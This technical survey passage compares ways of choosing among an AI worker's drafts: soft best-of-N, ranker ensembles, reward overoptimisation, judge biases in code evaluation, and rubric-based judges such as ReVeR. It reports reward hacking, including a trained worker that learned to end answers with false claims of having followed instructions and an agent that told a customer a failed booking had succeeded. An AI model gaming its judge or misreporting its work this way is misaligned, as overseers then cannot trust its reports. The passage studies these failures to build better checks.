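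Soft best-of-N reduces the ranker's influence by having the supervisor draw a draft at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scores. Three drafts with scores of 3, 2 and 1 would have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying the scores by a larger constant before taking the exponential brings the method closer to ordinary best-of-N, and a smaller constant brings it closer to picking each draft with equal probability.

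Aouad and colleagues tested the same weighting on pools of 8,192 answers. Its best gains followed the same law as those of ordinary best-of-N, with almost the same fit. Soft selection gives a supervisor finer control over how hard to select, but these results give no reason to think it escapes the limit set by the training data.

### Asking several rankers

An ensemble scores every draft with several rankers and combines the results, for instance by taking the average or the lowest score. If only one of three rankers overrates a draft that contains an invented figure, taking the lowest score keeps that ranker from raising the draft's combined score. This may not help when all three rankers were trained on the same comparisons, because they may all overrate the draft.

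Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. In the title of one, Eisenstein and colleagues state that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The cost of ranking rises in proportion to the number of rankers. Several small reward models cost little compared with running the worker, but three frontier judges reading long coding sessions may not.

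### The risk at 4 to 16 attempts

Results have worsened at fairly small N, but only under poor conditions. Jinnai and colleagues cite an experiment by Dubois and colleagues (2023) in which quality fell above N = 16. The ranker had learned from data with a quarter of the labels wrong, about as often as human annotators disagree. In their own work, Jinnai and colleagues saw a decline above N = 32 with a ranker that had little training data. In the cases that Yano and colleagues singled out, accuracy fell from N = 32 onwards with the RewardBench 2 model and only after 256 or 512 with three Skywork models.

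Overoptimisation is probably a minor risk at 4 to 16 attempts if the ranker has plenty of relevant training data. But the evidence for this comes mostly from chat answers and short problems, and the evidence from agents is less reassuring. Shum and colleagues found that rankers trained on fewer than 5,000 agent trajectories could make worse choices as the number of attempts grew, and many teams will have fewer than that. The invented-figure example also shows that a decline can start before 16 attempts if one in a hundred exploits a blind spot in the ranker. An agent trained against a similar ranker may produce such attempts more often.

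Some bad results in small pools have a different cause. Two of the trained rankers described earlier, a critic of coding sessions and AgentRM's ranker on Qwen's tool queries, made results much worse with only eight and five attempts, respectively. A large drop with so few attempts suggests that the ranker scored worse attempts higher from the start, as in the phase of steady decline. If so, reducing N would limit the damage, but only a better ranker would fix it. ARCANE's baseline, by contrast, stayed flat.

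A team can check for both problems by grading 16 attempts at each of a few dozen tasks and having the ranker score them all. It can then calculate the average grade of the ranker's pick for every smaller N without running the agent again, because each group of N attempts within the 16 is a possible pool. For instance, at N = 4, the ranker picks the highest-scoring of the 16 attempts in a quarter of the groups. Gao and colleagues used this method to draw their curves. If the average grade falls between one attempt and two, the team needs another ranker. If it falls only between 8 and 16, the team can stop at 8.

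## What a judge rewards when no criteria are written down

When a judge overrates a bad draft, the draft usually has a feature that the judge rewards but the user doesn't want. Without a rubric, researchers have to infer the judge's criteria from its choices. In programming, these inferences suggest that judges give less weight than developers do to readability and more to whether the code follows the expected logic. Writing criteria down doesn't always correct a judge. It helps most when each criterion is clearly either met or not met, and part of the gain credited to rubrics seems to come from giving the judge better evidence.

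### Inferring criteria from choices

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 13 rankers with those of developers on about 500 pairs each of code completions, edits to code the developer had highlighted, and chat answers. The rankers were seven general-purpose models, four trained judges and two small reward models. For completions and chat answers, the prompt asked judges to consider factors such as "relevance, accuracy, and style". The prompt for edits named no factors.

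To find out what lay behind the choices, Mittal and colleagues had GPT-4o describe how the candidates differed in a sample of pairs, and three engineers wrote down their reasons for preferring one candidate to the other. A model merged the results into ten qualities for each kind of help, such as conciseness or error handling. GPT-5.1 then compared the two candidates in every pair on every quality. Its mark s was 1 if candidate B had more of the quality, −1 if A had more and 0 if they were level. Logistic regression then estimated the weight β of each quality in the choices, using a model that, leaving out any constant term, is

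P(picks B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ β(i) · s(i))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores replaced by a weighted sum of the differences in each quality. If a quality has a weight of 0.7 and the candidates are otherwise equal, the one with more of it wins 67% of the time. Mittal and colleagues estimated one set of weights from the developers' choices and another from each ranker's choices, then subtracted the developers' weights from each ranker's.

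The weights describe a pattern in the ranker's choices, which may differ from what caused those choices. A judge that seems to reward error handling could be responding to something that tends to accompany it. The method also misses any quality that neither GPT-4o nor the engineers named.

### Differences between judges and developers

The table shows some of the largest differences for well-known models and two results that conflict. The last column converts each difference into the chance that the ranker picks the candidate with more of the quality when developers would split evenly between the two. This assumes that the ranker's other weights match the developers'.

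| Kind of help | Quality | Ranker | Difference in weight | Chance of picking the candidate with more of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Explicit, clear code | GPT-5 | −0.500 | 38% |
| Completion | Explicit, clear code | Reward model (2B) | −0.721 | 33% |
| Completion | Expected function and logic | GPT-5 | +0.574 | 64% |
| Completion | Expected function and logic | Reward model (2B) | +0.691 | 67% |
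| Chat | Detailed explanation of the code | GPT-5 | +0.355 | 59% |
| Chat | Detail specific to the problem | GPT-5 mini | −0.625 | 35% |
| Edit | Explicit, clear code | DeepSeek-R1 | −0.534 | 37% |
| Edit | Explicit, clear code | Skywork-Critic 70B | +0.489 | 62% |

In one example, two completions began a function that analyses share prices. One wrote out the starting case, and the other left it to the general loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges whose verdicts didn't depend on the order of the candidates preferred the other.

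The individual figures are less certain than they look. Mittal and colleagues tested 390 differences (13 rankers on 30 qualities) and report 35 as significant, but about 20 would pass a 5% test by chance even if none were real. Their test also treats the developers' weights as exact, although these are estimated from the same 500 or so pairs. When they pooled the rankers, eight of the 30 qualities still showed a significant gap, which is better evidence that some of the differences are real. But every ranker was compared with the same estimate for developers, so an error in that estimate would look like a bias that all the rankers share.

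The rankers were also poor at predicting which candidate a developer would choose. On pairs where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, the best judge agreed with developers on 68% of completions, 56% of edits and 67% of chat answers. If a supervisor settled the inconsistent pairs by tossing a coin, the best judges would agree with developers on about 65%, 54% and 64%, based on the published figures. Developers' choices are hard for people to predict too. On 30 pairs of each kind, the majority view of human annotators matched the original developer's choice 83%, 67% and 70% of the time.

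Mittal and colleagues didn't test whether adding the missing criteria to the prompt would bring the judges' choices closer to the developers'. As in RewardBench, the two candidates in each pair came from different models rather than one worker.

### Length, style and a model's own writing

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that language models recognise and favour their own outputs. If the judge's own model wrote all eight drafts and the judge gives each the same bonus, their order doesn't change. The bonus matters when the pool contains drafts by several models. It could also matter if some of a worker's drafts resemble the judge's own writing more than others, but the paper's experiments didn't measure that. They used one 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and judge,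 with no other judge for comparison.

Length is different because one worker's attempts can vary a lot in length. Mittal and colleagues conclude that judges prefer longer explanations of code in chat, while developers prefer shorter ones. However, they measured how clear and detailed the explanations were, which is not quite the same as length. Four judges gave this quality significantly more weight than developers did, although the prompt told the judges not to let length influence their verdict. That instruction may have had little effect because a judge can count added detail as a merit separate from length.

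In agent work, Quinn and colleagues found no sign that long records earn undeserved credit. Their judge, using a generic list of criteria, wrongly passed 5 of the 18 failed attempts in the shortest third and none of the 17 in the longest third. Long failed attempts may contain more visible errors. Their counts don't support their other claim, that fluent narration fools a generic judge. On the airline tasks, where most of the errors occurred, the judge passed 3 of 8 failures by the more elaborate agent and, by subtraction, 4 of 8 by the plainer one.

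Style can become a larger problem when developers train the worker against a judge. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a 7-billion-parameter worker using Rubric-ARM, a ranker that compares answers with a written rubric. The worker's score on Arena-Hard, a test of chat answers, rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 after an adjustment for style. On 541 prompts with strict formatting rules, 56 of its answers ended by claiming to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training, while its strict score fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. The written rubric therefore didn't protect the ranker from confident claims. A supervisor that uses the same ranker to choose among such a worker's drafts would probably reward such claims too.

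### Changing the criteria on the same trajectories

Quinn and colleagues tested whether better criteria make a judge less likely to pass failed work. The agent handled retail and airline requests in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service and checks the final state of a database. The judge saw the agent's actions, the tool results and the final answer, but not the result of the database check.

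One version of the judge used a generic, hand-written rubric. To improve the rubric, Quinn and colleagues ran this judge on 85 attempts with known outcomes. They then showed a model the cases the judge got wrong and asked for a revised rubric based on visible signs of success. After several rounds, they kept the rubric that did best on 26 other attempts. Its five criteria covered checking the user's identity, verifying the order, fulfilling the request, using tools without errors and communicating clearly. A third version of the judge used the generic rubric plus four labelled examples.

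All three versions then judged the same 62 new attempts, of which 10 had succeeded.

| What guides the judge | False passes (of 52 failures) | False fails (of 10 successes) | Successes among passed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic criteria | 9 | 8 | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Generic criteria and four examples | 17 | 7 | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Induced criteria | 6 | 8 | 2 of 8 (25%) |

Every judge had some criteria, so the generic version is the closest to a rubric-free baseline. The induced list applies to every task in the benchmark, so it isn't a task-specific rubric either.

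False passes fell from nine to six, a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. The two lists led to different verdicts on only three attempts, all of them failures that the induced criteria caught. If neither list were better, all three differences would favor the same list a quarter of the time.

In one of the three, a booking call returned "payment amount does not add up", yet the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The generic judge had the same record and still passed the attempt. Specific criteria seem to have led the judge to examine more than the final message, although the main criterion it marked as violated was, oddly, the one about checking the customer's identity.

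Neither version would be much use for best-of-N. The judge also scored each attempt, and its scores ranked successes above failures no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500 for the generic criteria and 0.485 for the induced ones. A 7-billion-parameter judge may be too weak for this task whatever its criteria. On WebShop, which gives partial credit, the judge wrongly passed 22 of 47 failures with the induced criteria and 23 with the generic ones. Its scores followed the true rewards slightly better with the induced criteria, with a rank correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.37. That comparison covers only 56 attempts, at various tasks rather than one.

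### Why false passes cost more

Quinn and colleagues argue that a false pass lets a broken agent into use, while a false fail only costs a retry. In best-of-N, the difference follows from how the supervisor chooses. Suppose it picks at random among the candidates that the judge passed. If the judge passes a share t of good candidates and a share f of bad ones, then

odds that a passed candidate is good = (good candidates / bad candidates) × (t / f).

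If a worker that succeeds a quarter of the time makes eight attempts, and the judge misjudges 20% of successes and 20% of failures, the odds that a passing attempt is good are (1/3) × (0.8/0.2), or 4 to 3. Including the rare cases in which nothing passes and the supervisor picks from the whole pool, the chosen attempt is good 56% of the time. Halving the false passes (f = 0.1) raises this to 68%, while halving the false fails (t = 0.9) raises it only to 59%. Rejecting a success often does no harm because another success is still in the pool, but every failure that passes lowers the chance of choosing a success.

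This holds only if the judge already accepts most good work. In the τ-bench test, it rejected eight out of ten successes, so t was 0.2. Raising t to 0.4 would double the odds, as would halving the false passes, so false fails are as serious as false passes for such a judge.

### Benchmarks where rubric-free judges lead

Liu and Wang built ReVeR, a ranker with two 4-billion-parameter models. One reads the instruction and writes a rubric, and the other marks each answer separately, running short Python programs when a criterion involves counting or arithmetic. The rubric contains hard rules, marked 0 or 1, and graded principles, marked from 0 to 100. The answer's score is

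score = hard rules met + (sum of principle marks) / (101 × number of principles).

The second term is always less than one, so principles only decide between answers that meet the same number of hard rules.

Liu and Wang compared ReVeR with other rankers on several benchmarks. One of these, RRM-32B, reasons before giving a verdict but gets no written rubric. On RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, it beat every rubric-based ranker that judged each case once. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

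| Ranker | Written rubric | RewardBench, chat | RewardBench, hard | RM-Bench, chat | JudgeBench, knowledge | JudgeBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | no | 94.7 | 81.1 | 73.9 | 69.5 | 79.9 |
| RRM-7B | no | 77.7 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 61.4 | 54.4 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | yes | 89.4 | 79.6 | 69.2 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| ReVeR (4B) | yes | 85.4 | 74.3 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 72.9 |
| ReVeR, five judgments | yes | 90.5 | 78.9 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 83.9 |

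Another family of 32-billion-parameter models, RM-R1, scored slightly higher than RRM-32B on RewardBench and RM-Bench. It is a less clear example of judging without a rubric because Chen and colleagues list it among methods that score separate dimensions of quality.

Size probably explains much of RRM-32B's lead. The 7-billion-parameter version did worse than Rubric-ARM-8B in four of the five columns, and no rubric-based ranker in the comparison had 32 billion parameters. These results show that a capable judge can do well without written criteria, but not that a rubric would make it worse. Repeated judging also narrows the gap. With five judgments per answer, ReVeR overtook RRM-32B on JudgeBench's reasoning questions, though it used more computation.

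### When a written list helps and when it narrows

ReVeR's results with its two kinds of criteria suggest that checkable requirements are the most useful. On 123 instruction-following pairs from RubricBench, which supplies expert-written rubrics for comparison, ReVeR chose correctly 76% of the time when hard rules decided the result and 43% when principles did. The second figure comes from only about 43 pairs, so it may be no different from guessing. Across all the benchmarks, principles favoured the better answer in 58–59% of the pairs that tied on hard rules. Like the vaguer criteria for code patches, principles leave much of the decision to the judge.

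A wrong criterion can make a judge ignore a fault it might otherwise notice. In one RubricBench case, a user asked what the savings would be from "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. One answer asked for the missing details. The other assumed 3% interest but miscalculated the result as about $337,000 instead of $291,000. Rubric-ARM's rubric required the answer to multiply an annual amount by the number of years, although the user hadn't mentioned an annual amount. Its judge preferred the answer with the wrong figure every time, because that answer at least gave a number. ReVeR's rubric accepted either a request for details or a stated assumption, and required any arithmetic to be correct, so its judge chose the answer that asked for details. The weak models' rubrics for code patches did similar damage when the models misread the bug.

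A rubric can also leave out criteria that matter. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics for things that users expect but never say, which are easy to miss when a model works only from the instruction. On RubricBench, the rubrics from ReVeR's first training stage matched 31% of the experts' criteria for chat prompts and 47% for instruction-following prompts. A judge that marked strictly against these rubrics would ignore more than half of the experts' criteria. A judge without a rubric could still consider the missing criteria if it had learned to value them.

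However, matching the experts' criteria had little effect on accuracy. Liu and Wang trained the rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to the right choice. Its rubrics then agreed less with the experts' criteria on both sets of prompts, but accuracy hardly changed, from 52.7% to 52.3% on chat and from 61.0% to 62.1% on instruction following. The new rubrics contained more graded principles, which produced fewer ties. A ranker can therefore choose about as well with a less faithful rubric, at least on pairs like these, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the written criteria are the right ones.

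Even with a good rubric, a judge may apply its own criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case in which a rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer for not explicitly calling a measure necessary, though the rubric didn't require this. Such errors aren't always common. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a judge gave the same mark as human raters on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. Its most frequent error was giving full credit for a criterion that the humans considered only partly met.

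### Criteria or evidence

ReVeR's gains could come from its rubric, its Python interpreter or its training. Liu and Wang don't report its results without the interpreter, but their comparison includes rankers with different combinations of rubric and interpreter. The table shows each ranker's accuracy on pairs of answers to prompts from IFEval and IFBench, which contain instructions that code can check.

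| Ranker | Written rubric | Interpreter | IFEval pairs | IFBench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | no | no | 60.2 | 60.8 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | yes | no | 70.8 | 65.9 |
| TIR-Judge-8B | no | yes | 83.0 | 68.4 |
| ReVeR (4B) | yes | yes | 83.3 | 75.9 |

On IFEval pairs, the ranker with only an interpreter did almost as well as ReVeR, which has both a rubric and an interpreter. The rubric may have added more on IFBench, where ReVeR led by 7.5 points. The two are different models with different training, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much each factor contributed. An untrained model of the same size, using ReVeR's full procedure, averaged 57.0% over all the benchmarks, while ReVeR averaged 68.1% after its first stage of training and 69.1% after its second.

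One case comes close to isolating the effect of letting the judge run code. The instruction required the letter p to appear at least 15 times, and both ReVeR and Rubric-ARM included that rule in their rubrics. ReVeR's judge used a program to count, found 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge read the answers without using a program to count and chose the wrong one in all six.

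Liu and Wang also tested best-of-N with up to 16 answers from a 7-billion-parameter worker. On IFEval, ReVeR's choices scored 85.1%, compared with 75.3% for a single sample and 89.9% for the oracle. On MulDimIF, another test of precise instructions, the three figures were 60.3%, 49.2% and 69.5%. ReVeR recovered 67% and 55% of the possible gain on the two tests, while the strongest competing ranker recovered 41% and 30%. ReVeR did better with four answers than any competitor did with 16. These are good results for a small ranker, but both tests reward meeting requirements that a program can check. They are weaker evidence of how well ReVeR would judge a report whose main weakness is a poor explanation of the fall in margin.

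A judge of agent work often lacks the record of what the agent did. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and inserted one fault at a time into correct runs. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge received the desk's written procedure in every condition. The table gives the share of runs with these hidden faults that the judge flagged, minus the share of matching correct runs it flagged.

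| What the judge saw | What it was asked to do | Difference in flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |

The first result is zero because a judge given only the reply can't distinguish the faulty runs from the correct ones, whatever rubric it uses. Access to the steps accounted for 0.69 of the improvement, and the instruction to check them accounted for the other 0.31.

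The instruction to check each step wasn't enough for every judge or every fault. A judge with 8 billion parameters flagged all 100 correct runs. The larger judge flagged none, but it often missed promises that Mohammadi had added to the final reply. It caught one of the four invented promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 faulty runs.
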